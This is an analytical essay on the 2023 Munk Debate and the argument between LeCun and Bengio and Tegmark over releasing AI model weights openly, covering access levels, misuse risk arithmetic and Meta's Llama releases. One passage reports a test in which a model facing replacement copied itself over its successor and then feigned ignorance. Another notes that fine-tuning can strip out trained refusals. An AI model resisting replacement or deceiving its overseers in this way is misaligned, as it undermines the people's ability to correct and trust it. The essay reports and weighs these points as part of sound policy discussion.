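# Open AI research as safeguard or proliferation risk: LeCun against Bengio and Tegmark at the 2023 Munk Debate

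## The debate in Toronto and what "open" means

The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence took place on 22 June 2023 at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat", and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The Aurea Foundation, a Canadian charity, has run the Munk Debates since 2008, and the audience votes before and after hearing the speakers.

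The debaters argued in part over whether AI developers should share their work openly. LeCun held that AI is safer when anyone can inspect and use it than when a few firms control it. Bengio and Tegmark held that openly releasing very powerful systems would arm people who mean harm. Both positions are about safety, but they differ over whether a powerful technology is more dangerous with a few owners or a great many users, and over how well most users could defend themselves against the most malicious ones.

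### The debaters and the motion

Bengio, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, often described as the Nobel Prize of computing, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind systems such as ChatGPT. Munk Debates' event notice, *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists LeCun as vice-president and chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook, and as a professor at New York University. Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute and author of a popular book on AI, had argued against much the same motion in a Munk podcast two years earlier, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021).

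Tegmark, a physicist and machine-learning researcher at MIT, was president of the Future of Life Institute. In March 2023 the institute had published "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter calling for a temporary halt to the most ambitious AI work. *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a Global Nerdy blog post from the week after the debate, noted the institute's role in the letter. LeCun, by contrast, was a senior employee of Meta, which had just begun giving its own language model to outside researchers.

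Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, wondered whether LeCun's optimism was sincere or came from working at Meta. Von Wendt admitted to heavy bias towards the other side, and later events count somewhat against the suspicion. LeCun has since left Meta for his own company, AMI Labs, and Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports views at least as optimistic as those of 2023. However, LeCun still has a commercial stake in AI.

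Rudyard Griffiths, who chairs the series, moderated. Each debater gave a six-minute opening statement and then a short rebuttal. An open discussion of about 40 minutes followed, and then closing statements.

Griffiths had also interviewed all four beforehand, and The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, published the conversations. He defined an existential risk as the end of human civilisation, or a setback so severe that civilisation never regains its earlier course, and told Mitchell that the organisers had deliberately set the bar high. For the debate itself he seems to have used a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: a threat of premature extinction for intelligent life from Earth, or of permanent and drastic damage to its potential. The only evidence for this is a machine-made outline of the recording, Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, but it fits the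 wording of the interviews. Neither definition covers a wave of AI-assisted fraud or a terrible attack from which humanity recovers. Someone who expected open release to do serious but recoverable damage therefore had good reason to vote against the motion.

The motion set a high bar for severity but a very low one for probability. "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent," Tegmark said, while LeCun called the risk negligible. *Munk Debate on AI*, an October 2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes both remarks and concludes that the debaters were not really disputing the literal motion. It suggests better motions, including "Researchers should open source frontier AI models", where a frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. That motion would have set LeCun squarely against Bengio and Tegmark. It is harder to tell which side Mitchell,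 who argued mostly that superhuman AI is remote, would have taken.

Openness came up only in passing. Von Wendt's post summarizes the four debaters' positions in a ten-row table, where openness appears once, as half of an entry on LeCun's talking points. LeCun did not raise the subject in the interview recorded before the debate. Bengio came closer, saying that the main danger was a very powerful technology that many people can easily get hold of.

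### The vote

Before the speeches, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against. Griffiths called it extraordinary that 92% said they were prepared to change their minds. At the end of the evening the voting system broke down, and the organisers asked for the second vote by email.

Two results are in circulation. Von Wendt took from the video a final figure of 61% for the motion, a drop of six points. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the official page, records a swing of three points and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, because the series awards victory to the side that gains support. A comment under von Wendt's post goes most of the way to reconciling them: Munk Debates later put up a tally of 64% to 36%, so the 61% was probably an early count. (The same comment, like Global Nerdy, gives the gain as four points, and guesses that rounding explains the difference.)

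Three points is a small shift in a series where swings have reached 28, and it may not reflect any real change. Munk Debates has not said how many people replied to the email. If 500 did, and they were a random sample of the hall, chance alone would give an error of about four points either way. The sample is very unlikely to have been random, since people who vote from home may well differ from those who don't. In a news item posted six days later, Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions. The figures don't show this, because a net shift of three points is compatible with many people switching in both directions.

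Even a reliable vote count would be poor evidence of the audience's views on openness. Someone could vote for the motion and still favour open release, because they think the worst outcome is one company controlling a superhuman system. Someone who voted against it because fraud and hacking do not end civilisation could still want developers to keep their strongest models to themselves. The winning side also gave two different reasons for its conclusion. In von Wendt's summary, LeCun expected superhuman AI and trusted engineers to keep it under control, whereas Mitchell did not expect it in the foreseeable future. Mitchell's reason has no bearing on who should have access to AI models, and nobody knows how many votes it won.

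### What a developer can open

The debaters usually said "open source", a term from software with a fairly exact meaning: anyone may use, study, change and pass on the code. An AI model has more parts than a program. Elizabeth Seger, a researcher at the London think tank Demos, listed them in a podcast for the Carnegie Council: the code that trained the model, the code that runs it, the training data, documentation of how the model was developed, and the weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. A developer can share any of these parts and withhold the rest. Seger said that people who speak of open-source AI very often mean only that the weights are available.

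Three kinds of openness matter for the dispute. The oldest is open research, the publication of methods, results and code. Readers learn how to build something similar but still have to find the data and pay for the computing, which can be extremely expensive for the largest models. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them without paying to train the model. A full release adds the training code, training data and documentation, so that outsiders can check how the model was made and try to reproduce it. Strictly speaking, only a full release counts as open source, or something close to it.

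In practice there are more steps than three. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, laid out six levels of access some months before the debate:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer uses the model
- gradual or staged access, where the developer widens release over time
- hosted access, where people use a model that runs on someone else's computers
- cloud or API access, where outside programs send requests to the model through an interface
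- downloadable access
- fully open

Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, saw a tension between concentrating power and limiting risk at every level of openness. A similar tension divided the debaters in Toronto. Solaiman also found that large companies tend to keep their powerful systems closed. Full releases have come mostly from other developers. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) associates them with smaller models from universities, governments and projects with social aims, such as the multilingual model BLOOM.

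*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023), published that November, divides the downloadable level into gated and ungated access. Some developers give the files only to applicants they approve, and others let anyone download them. Seger and colleagues use "open source" in its everyday sense only for ungated downloads and full release, and they stress that the benefits and risks depend on which parts a developer publishes.

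The step from API access to downloadable weights matters most for the argument over misuse. A customer of a closed model sends requests to the developer's computers and receives answers, but the model never leaves those computers. The developer can therefore watch for abuse, refuse certain requests and close an account. Toby Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists its three purposes as policy enforcement, monitoring and revocation.

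Someone with a model's weights can run it without an account on private hardware, where the developer can't see what they do, and can copy it for others. In the podcast, Seger compared weights to an MP3 file, which is a meaningless string of numbers until a player turns it into music. With the software to run the weights, a person can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples to change what it does. Fine-tuning takes relatively little data and computing, and the same technique that adapts a model to a hospital's records can train it for something malicious. The refusals that the developer trained into the model also depend on the weights, so a person who can change the weights can try to remove them. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can switch off a service but cannot recall the copies.

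The line between open and closed models is somewhat blurred, because some developers keep a model's weights private but let customers fine-tune it on their own examples through an interface. Seger regards this as a possible middle way.

Seger also pointed out that most of the harms people fear from open release require only the weights, whereas many of the benefits, such as understanding how a model came to be the way it is, also require the training code and documentation. If that is right, a weights-only release carries nearly all of the misuse risk but only part of the gain in transparency. The weights are still enough for a small firm or a university to build on a model it could never have afforded to train, which is a large benefit for LeCun's side.

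### Open models in the summer of 2023

When the four met in Toronto, the most prominent downloadable model weights had become public against their developer's wishes. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It published a paper on the training and the code for running the models, but released the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence that barred commercial use. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Copies spread from there, and people could run them with the code Meta had already published. Meta sent takedown requests, and Hugging Face and GitHub removed the copies they were hosting, but others remained on people's computers.

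Later uses of LLaMA illustrate both sides of the dispute. On 10 March a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, released llama.cpp, free software for running such models without a data centre. A group at Stanford fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA at modest cost to make Alpaca, which followed instructions roughly as a much larger OpenAI model did. In April the company Together AI began rebuilding the training data from Meta's published description, an example of what open research allows even without the original files. Some commentators welcomed the surge of cheap experiments, while others expected it to lead to more convincing spam.

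None of this was at the frontier. In Meta's own tests, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3, a 2020 model, on most benchmarks, and the largest version was competitive with the best models of 2022. The strongest system the debaters discussed was OpenAI's GPT-4, which was closed, and even Bengio told Griffiths before the debate that GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself. The disagreement over openness was about what developers should do with later, much stronger models, though LLaMA had already shown how quickly weights spread.

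On 18 July, less than four weeks after the debate, Meta released Llama 2 in versions of up to 70 billion parameters, with downloadable weights and permission for many commercial uses. Meta called the model open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, disputed the label because the licence forbade certain uses. Meta also did not release the training data.

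## LeCun's case that openness protects against control by a few firms

LeCun had argued inside Meta for releasing Llama 2, and in public he defended the release mainly as a check on corporate power. Speaking to Fast Company Middle East around that time, he imagined a future in which people stop going to Google or Facebook and simply talk to a virtual assistant. Unless outsiders could build on the underlying models, he argued, a small group of Silicon Valley engineers would end up in control of the technology. Over the next three years he developed this into an argument with five steps:

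1. AI assistants will come to mediate most of what people read, watch and learn.
2. Whoever controls the assistants will therefore control people's information.
3. Every assistant has biases, and no single company can represent all the world's languages, cultures and political views.
4. Systems that many people can inspect, correct and adapt therefore deserve more trust than closed ones.
5. Restricting open AI in the name of safety would leave the field to a few companies.

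On stage in Toronto, LeCun seems to have made only the fourth point. In Video Highlight's machine-made outline, he compares future AI systems to Wikipedia, where millions of people contribute and check knowledge. He then presents a choice between closed and open systems and predicts that open ones will bring a new era of enlightenment. The outline has nothing from him on cultural diversity or corporate lobbying, though it could easily have missed a sentence or two.

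### The posts of autumn 2023

The lobbying charge came that autumn. In October, LeCun asked on Facebook for a "silent majority" of AI scientists who trusted the technology to speak up. Bengio replied with objections about governance and the risks of open-source platforms, according to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash*.

On 29 October, in a post on X quoted by DailyAI, LeCun accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying". He wrote that they were attempting regulatory capture, which means shaping an industry's rules to suit themselves. He warned that if regulation wiped out open-source AI, a few companies from the American West Coast and China would control people's "entire digital diet". According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he also named Hinton,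 Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell as exceptions in an academic community that mostly supported open research.

LeCun accused the executives of bad faith and the scientists only of naivety. In a post to Hinton, quoted by Business Insider, he wrote that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently" helping companies that wanted to protect their business. He may have been right about the lobbying, but the risks could still be real, because a company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer.

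The prediction also assumes very broad restrictions. A rule that covered only the most powerful models would not affect most open developers. LeCun opposed such thresholds too. In posts collected on Hugging Face, he asked governments to regulate products and applications but not research and development. This distinction is fairly clear for a closed product but much harder to draw for open weights, which are released as a research result and may be part of many products a month later. A hospital that adopted an open model would answer to a regulator, but it is unclear whether the model's developer would answer to anyone.

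On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, LeCun called the concentration of power "a much bigger danger than everything else" (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

### Wikipedia and the printing press

Wikipedia works because a reader who spots an error can fix it for everyone, and an editor who dislikes the change can undo it. Open weights allow neither, because nobody can read a file of weights as they would an article, and a person who fine-tunes a copy changes only that copy.

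Open-source software is a better comparison, and LeCun turned to it in July 2025, when Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic* asked him for empirical evidence that openness makes AI safer. According to Digital Watch's transcript, *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun answered that the software that runs the internet is open, and its faults get fixed faster because more people look at it. He added that academics have done many safety studies that would be very difficult without models they could run and modify themselves. This second answer is direct evidence, and Bengio accepts the point. In his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that his own group relies on open models for its safety research. However, this only shows that openness helps people find faults, and the copies already in circulation still have those faults.

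The printing press also came up in Toronto, although Video Highlight's outline does not name the speaker. LeCun has since used the comparison himself. At UN Open Source Week in New York in 2026, he said that limiting access to AI on security grounds was like limiting the use of the press in the 15th century, and called it "medieval obscurantism". *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) gives the full speech. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he also said at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had resisted printing, which later brought mass literacy and the Enlightenment.

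The comparison rests on LeCun's view that language models spread knowledge rather than produce it. If that is all they do, restricting them looks a lot like censorship. The comparison fits less well with a system that can act on the information it has, which a book cannot do. The reply in Toronto was similarly that a superhuman AI could design new technology itself, which would make it different in kind from any earlier invention.

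### Making AI safe like a turbojet

LeCun could favour openness partly because he expected AI to become safe through ordinary engineering. He told Griffiths before the debate that it made no sense to demand proof that human-level AI would be safe, because nobody had yet invented the design for it. "It's like asking for turbojets to be safe in 1930," he said in the interview published by The Hub.

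On stage, LeCun said engineers would first build a system about as smart as a mouse, check that it behaved properly, and only then build a slightly smarter one, with safety measures at every stage. In the interview he added that the early systems would run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where people could switch them off. He said that if nobody could make the technology safe, people would not build it, just as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars in the 1950s.

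LeCun also had in mind a design he calls objective-driven AI. Such a system would search for actions that achieve a stated goal while staying within fixed guardrails, and would be unable to do anything else. He had not built it and told Griffiths that he did not know whether it worked. Two years later he told Thompson that choosing the right objectives and guardrails was still "not a solved problem".

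Tegmark, who spoke before LeCun, attacked the premise in his opening statement by answering one of LeCun's earlier tweets. He argued that technology's "blast radius" keeps growing, from rocks to bombs to nuclear and biological weapons. Gradual refinement may work for weaker technologies because people survive the accidents and learn from them, but a single error with a superhuman intelligence could be fatal, leaving nobody to correct it.

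LeCun answered that the errors would come early, in systems too weak to do much damage. The LessWrong post *Munk Debate on AI* defends him on this point, suggesting that an empirical approach may be the most realistic way to make AI safe. Bengio replied on stage that anyone who proposes solutions to the safety problem has admitted that the problem exists. That is a fair debating point, but LeCun never denied that safety takes work; he disputed how likely that work is to fail.

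The disagreement is over whether engineers can learn enough about strong systems from the failures of weak ones. In his 2025 talk Bengio described a test by Apollo, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. A model that had learned it would be replaced copied itself over the new version and then pretended not to know what had happened. This gives LeCun's side some support, since researchers caught the behaviour in a controlled experiment, when it did no harm. Bengio draws the opposite lesson, that a more capable model may understand that people are reading its reasoning and learn to hide its plans. If he is right, engineers will learn little about later systems from a test that the mouse-sized system passes.

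By 2025 LeCun was saying that an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous as the next jetliner was to blow up. Thompson objected that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world, while AI has almost no regulation. LeCun answered that medical AI and driver-assistance systems already need testing and official approval, and that chatbots do not because their risk of causing major harm is small. With this answer he conceded a good deal to Tegmark, who had told Griffiths that AI companies, like drug companies, should have to persuade experts that a product is safe before selling it. The jetliner comparison is also weak because the estimate for jetliners is based on decades of flights, and no comparable record can exist for machines that nobody has built.

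The turbojet argument also fits badly with open release. LeCun's method depends on being able to stop when something goes wrong. Regulators can ground aircraft until a dangerous engine fault is fixed, but nobody can halt the use of every copy of a released model.

LeCun might reply that today's models are too limited for this to matter. In 2023 he called the language models behind ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe", because nobody can fully control their output, and bet that they would disappear within five years. Yet Llama 2, which he wanted Meta to release, is the same type of model. The two positions are consistent only if such models can't do great harm. His case for releasing them depends more on their limited abilities than on good engineering, so it gets weaker as they improve.

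### How much power open weights share

Bengio agrees with more of LeCun's argument than the 2023 posts suggest. In the Business Insider report, he called existential risk one problem and the concentration of power "the number two" problem. In the 2025 talk, he said open-weight models have a good political effect because they share power, "in a way". He also described a future in which a couple of countries and a few companies have superintelligent AI, keep it under control, and use it to dominate everyone else economically, politically and militarily.

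They disagree about the remedy. Bengio wants states and international organisations to manage the most advanced AI together as a global public good, because he doesn't trust markets or national rivalry to do it. Giving everyone the weights would spread power to terrorists and rogue states too. LeCun usually answers that well-meaning users outnumber malicious ones and are better funded.

Bengio's remedy has a serious practical weakness because it requires cooperation between governments that are competing over the technology, whereas a company can publish its weights without waiting for a treaty. Bengio admitted that progress on regulation was not encouraging.

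A firm or university that builds on open weights can keep using them if the developer raises prices or goes bankrupt, which gives it much more independence than a customer of a closed model has. But the recipients still can't train the next model. LeCun acknowledged this at the UN, where he said that most countries can't necessarily afford to build their own language model or may lack the talent. Some can, he added, but the results are "good, they're not great". The supply of strong open models therefore depends on whether the few companies and states that can pay for them keep giving them away.

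LeCun expects AI to develop as operating systems did. He told Thompson that one or two open platforms would dominate, as Linux does on servers, with a few proprietary systems serving niche markets. But Linux does not depend on a single sponsor, because volunteers and rival companies can maintain its code. If Meta had stopped work after Llama 2, the model's users could have kept adapting it, but few could have paid to train a Llama 3.

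Meta also had its own reasons to release its models openly. The Decoder suggested in 2023 that the company wanted them to become an operating system for AI applications, as Google's Android is for phones. Meta could then sell services to developers who already built on its standard. The same article defended LeCun's sincerity, arguing that he could work wherever he liked and may have started the open strategy himself. His later account supports this. According to French Tech Journal, he and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, argued "vehemently" for releasing Llama 2 in weekly leadership debates until Mark Zuckerberg agreed. A commercial motive makes future releases less certain, though the weights already released are no less useful.

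### Meta's retreat and LeCun's new project

Meta did change course. In 2025 Zuckerberg set up a new group, TBD Lab, between the Llama organisation and FAIR, the research laboratory where LeCun worked. FAIR's researchers were drawn into work on short-term goals, and there was talk of restricting what they could publish. LeCun left and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models.

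At VivaTech in 2026, the journalist Steven Levy told LeCun that people no longer look to Meta to carry the torch for open AI. "Carrying the PyTorch," LeCun replied, a pun on the free software that Meta created and that much of the field uses to build models. This is only a partial answer, because PyTorch helps people who can already afford to train a model, and LeCun's argument was about those who can't.

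French Tech Journal says the open frontier now belongs to Chinese laboratories. This is awkward for the fifth step of LeCun's argument. He had warned that safety rules would kill open AI in the West, but Meta pulled back from open models without any ban, which suggests that a company's own strategy can close models just as effectively as rules can. At VivaTech, LeCun still blamed the safety camp and accused Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal".

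LeCun does not regard the Chinese lead as a disaster. He told Thompson in 2025 that his colleagues had learned tricks from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had learned from Llama. He added that the first Llama was really a French model, since 12 of its 13 builders worked in Paris. If the West closed its research, he said, its rivals would still get the ideas after a delay, and the West would slow itself down. Chinese open weights give the rest of the world more choice. They also reflect their makers' decisions about data and values, as Llama reflected Meta's, and by the third step of LeCun's argument, no such model is free of bias.

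His answer is Project Tapestry, which he started with colleagues at the AI Alliance, a non-profit that promotes open-source AI. As he explained at the UN, each country or institution would digitise its own cultural material and train on it with its own computers. It would share only the resulting parameters, so participants could build a common model without handing over their data. Anyone could then fine-tune that model for a particular population. A first workshop in Paris in May 2026 drew participants from India, Japan, Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates, several European countries and elsewhere, as well as from companies such as Nvidia and IBM. At the UN meeting, LeCun's case was supported by delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica, whose countries would otherwise only be customers.

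Tapestry fits the Wikipedia comparison better than Llama did, because many parties would contribute to one shared system. It would also reduce dependence on a single company's goodwill. It is unknown whether Tapestry can compete. LeCun himself said that people will use whichever system is best, so a model that is only more representative may attract few users. When Levy asked when Tapestry would happen, LeCun replied "It's happening now" and pointed to national models in Switzerland, the Emirates and India. Those separate projects show that public institutions and smaller countries can train models, but not that dozens of partners can jointly train one that matches the leading companies' best.

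In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a senior Google executive, LeCun allows that developers could raise the threshold for publishing research for geopolitical or safety reasons as work moves from basic science towards products. But he insists that secrecy has drawbacks, because publication lets other scientists catch mistakes, and he thinks superhuman AI is too hard a problem for any small team to solve in secret. Tegmark, who had called for a pause, would probably count any resulting slowdown as a benefit.

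## Bengio and Tegmark's case that open release arms bad actors

Tegmark's objection to open release would stand even if LeCun's engineers succeeded completely in making AI obey its owner. In the interview published by The Hub, he told Griffiths that AI could wipe people out in three ways. A system might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with human interests, a person might use an obedient system to do harm, or people might hand over so many jobs and decisions that they lose control of their future. In the second case, the danger comes from what some owners want. Tegmark gave the example of American mass shooters, who try to kill as many people as possible, and said many of them would probably tell a superintelligent AI to do the same.

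The growing "blast radius" he described on stage makes such people more dangerous. A gunman can kill dozens of people but does not threaten a country, let alone the species. If technology keeps increasing the damage one person can do, even a handful of murderous people may eventually be able to destroy a society. According to Video Highlight's outline, Tegmark specifically mentions someone exploiting superintelligent open-source AI.

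Tim Scarfe and David Foster, who discussed the debate on the podcast MLST, objected that he never gave a credible mechanism for extinction. He had sketched one in the interview, saying that an AI that does a year's research in nine hours could design a biological weapon for anyone who asked. But he did not explain how the attacker would then make and spread it.

Bengio told Griffiths that once many people could easily use AI smarter than humans, it was "almost certain" that someone, whether malicious or with a "misguided understanding of AI", would instruct it in a way that could lead to a major catastrophe. On stage he seems to have worried that someone might obtain the recipe for a highly intelligent machine, or its parameters, and use them to defeat cyber security or manipulate people over the internet. That concern would apply to open research as well as open weights.

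Misguided users could also cause a loss of control by giving an AI a strong drive to preserve itself. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio wrote that a small minority might do this on purpose because they value intelligence above humanity and would welcome AI overlords. LeCun's guardrails would not help against a copy whose owner had removed them.

### Attempts and successes

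In *FAQ on catastrophic AI risks* (2023), a blog post from two days after the debate, Bengio split the danger into four statements and asked experts to put a probability on each, assuming no major change in regulation:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell it to do something catastrophic.
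- C: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The approximate risk is then P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The bracketed term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Bengio left readers to estimate the probabilities but said that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the overall risk by almost the same factor.

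Wider access raises the chance that someone will attempt a catastrophe, even if almost every user is harmless. Suppose N people can use a very powerful model, and each independently attempts a catastrophe with probability p. The chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million and N is one million, that chance is about 63%. These figures are illustrative, not the debaters' estimates.

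However, most attempts may fail. If each succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − pq)^N. If q is one in a thousand, the 63% falls to about 0.1%. The table keeps p at one in a million and varies q and N.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (q) | 1,000 users | 1 million users | 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.01% | 9.5% | almost 100% |
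| Certain | 0.1% | 63% | almost 100% |

The two sides differ mainly over q. LeCun told Griffiths that misuse was a legitimate concern, and Mitchell called the bad-actor scenario the only plausible one on the other side. Neither denied that some people would try. They expected the attempts to fail, whereas Bengio and Tegmark thought a powerful enough AI would make success likely. (Mitchell also doubted that anyone would build such an AI in the foreseeable future.)

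But a small q is not reassuring on its own. A billion users would make about a thousand attempts, and defences that stop 999 in every 1,000 would still probably fail at least once. The table also supports Bengio's claim about access if attackers lose access at the same rate as everyone else. Careful vetting of users might exclude attackers at a higher rate, but restrictions would be less effective if determined groups could steal the weights.

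The assumption of independence is also too simple. An attacker who finds a working method may publish it, which raises q for everyone who tries next, but defenders can learn from failed attempts.

### Copies that nobody can withdraw

The risk also grows over time, so if the figures in the table are annual, a risk of 0.1% becomes about 1% over a decade. A developer can shut down a closed model after the first near miss, but nobody can withdraw published weights or stop users from removing the safeguards.

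It is unclear when Bengio or Tegmark first argued that open release arms bad actors. Neither used the argument in the interviews before the debate, and it does not appear in Video Highlight's outline of the debate itself. Bengio came close in his 2025 talk, when he said that once open models have dangerous capabilities, it is "impossible to prevent bad actors from using them". Tegmark's warning in Toronto that a single error with a superhuman AI could be fatal rests on a similar idea.

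The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave a more general version in January 2026, on a panel in Davos with Bengio. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson, asked whether people are safer when everyone has access to a powerful technology or when a few accountable people control it. According to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), Harari answered that nobody knows. He said people needed 200 years of terrible wars to learn how to build a benign industrial society. He added that what matters most is having a second chance after a wrong answer.

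This favours caution about release, because a developer can publish a withheld model later but can't withdraw one it has already published. But withholding may not be fully reversible either, since a company or government that gains enough power from a closed system might be impossible to dislodge.

### Whether defenders would have the better AI

Before anyone raised the misuse argument on stage, LeCun told Griffiths that the concern was as old as technology and that people have had countermeasures "since day one". He expected good people to have more powerful AI than bad actors because good people are far more numerous and better funded. His example was social networks' use of AI to take down hate speech and terrorist propaganda. On stage he added that automatic systems were removing a growing share of harmful posts.

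Content moderation is a forgiving test because some propaganda always gets through and society carries on. With a weapon that could kill millions, a high success rate is little comfort if one attack gets through. The filters also work because a company controls the platform where people post, and no one has similar control over what people do with downloaded weights.

LeCun's answer is also in some tension with his support for openness. If developers release their best models, attackers and defenders will have the same ones. Defenders could still run them with more computing power, which is probably what LeCun meant by good funding. They could instead keep their strongest models private and release weaker ones, but that is closer to Bengio's policy than to LeCun's.

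More powerful AI may not be enough to protect people if attack is easier than defence. LeCun acknowledged in Toronto that attackers sometimes have the advantage, but saw no reason to think they always would with AI. Bengio and Tegmark's argument only requires attackers to have the advantage in one area, if the damage there is large and hard to contain. A new virus, for example, might spread faster than people could make and distribute a vaccine, even if an AI designed the vaccine in a day.

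Good actors also need AI they can control. Bengio agreed in the FAQ that AI could help with defence, for example by detecting pathogens or strengthening cyber security, and that a large and diverse set of safe systems would help people counter a rogue one. But he said such defence probably requires safe AI. LeCun's objective-driven AI was still a proposal. If it fails and nobody finds another design, defenders will have no powerful system they can trust, while someone who only wants destruction may not care whether the AI stays under control.

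Bengio was most worried about a sudden jump, in which someone finds a better algorithm and builds an AI far ahead of all others. Having many defenders would then help little. This is a good reason for strict procedures at the laboratory that makes the discovery, but a weaker argument against openness in general, because one group might be less likely to get so far ahead if other researchers were following the work closely.

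LeCun seems not to have noticed how much his comparison with nuclear-powered cars and rockets helps his opponents. He told Griffiths that the projects ended because it was too dangerous to have nuclear energy "going around everywhere", partly because of the radiation and partly because of "various proliferation questions". Proliferation means the spread of a dangerous capability to more people or states, which is what Bengio and Tegmark feared from open release. LeCun can still argue that AI is far less dangerous than nuclear material, but his example implies that a useful technology that works as intended may be too dangerous to give to everyone.

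### Obstacles outside the computer

Mitchell replied without relying on better AI. On stage she said that terrorists could carry out a devastating attack with or without AI, because information on making weapons is already online. She said that to destroy humanity they would also have to get past many layers of institutions and technology, which would take a series of highly improbable events. In the interview she asked whether AI poses some special threat that other technologies don't. Researchers now call this marginal risk, the harm that an open release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools.

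Eric Xing, who builds open models at a university, made a similar argument at Davos. According to Digital Watch, he said that anyone can look up the idea of a nuclear bomb, but building one takes hard-to-get materials and laboratories. He argued that AI is software, so it has to get out of the computer before it can do physical harm. Bengio answered that people can act for the AI and that robots eventually will too. Xing replied that people also face checks.

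These obstacles probably explain why published information has led to so few catastrophes. They are strongest for nuclear weapons and weakest for cyberattacks, which need no special materials but are also much less likely to end civilisation. Tegmark feared an AI that invents weapons nobody has published, and we can infer little about that risk from old recipes being online. In the FAQ, Bengio added that an AI could pay organised criminals for help without their knowing who had hired them.

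Mitchell's view also does not support unrestricted release. When Griffiths suggested that regulation had helped contain the dangers of gene editing, Mitchell agreed and said she was optimistic that governments would do the same for AI. Some of the layers she relied on are therefore rules about who can do what.

Xing was more willing to accept losses. He compared AI to a virus that people learn to live with, which causes "some casualties" but leaves the population stronger. The comparison is reasonable for scams and minor hacking, but it holds only if enough people survive to adapt.

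### From Facebook to Davos

For most of his career, Bengio had shared LeCun's view on open release. In August 2023, he recalled in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that it had never crossed his mind that some code should not be available to everyone.

Bengio and LeCun argued publicly about open release that October, after LeCun urged a "silent majority" to speak up in a Facebook post. Bengio replied that he had supported open source all his adult life, but that openly releasing future, more powerful systems "would be like giving dangerous weapons to everyone". He pointed out that governments do not let just anyone build nuclear bombs, handle dangerous pathogens or fly passenger jets.

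LeCun rejected the comparison of AI with weapons, arguing that people design AI to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm, VentureBeat reported. He also disputed Bengio's claim that developers neglect safety, saying that a lot of money was already being spent on making AI safe and reliable. Jason Eisner, a research director at Microsoft and a professor at Johns Hopkins University, defended the comparison. Bengio agreed, adding that nobody could reduce the risk to zero but that restricting access to powerful systems would limit the harm.

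LeCun's answer is weak. Engineers design passenger jets to carry people, but governments still license the pilots because a jet can do enormous damage whatever its purpose. He would have done better to ask whether AI models are anywhere near as dangerous as jets or pathogens. According to DailyAI, he also wrote in his October post about corporate lobbying that Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research. But Bengio had not called for a ban, and in the FAQ he had proposed restricting access only for superhuman systems that were not demonstrably safe.

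His later statements are consistent with this. In the 2025 talk he accepted that open weights speed up development, help safety research and share power, and said that the question was not "black and white". He worried about frontier models that nobody had yet released. At Davos he called the open models of the day "net positive".

He also asked whether a biologist should publish the DNA sequence of a virus that could kill half the planet, and thought the answer was clearly no. If AI keeps improving, he said, it could eventually generate such sequences, and developers should not give everyone an AI that people can turn into a weapon. He wanted a few such systems, with control spread among several parties, and cited nuclear treaties and the European Union as evidence that countries can manage this.

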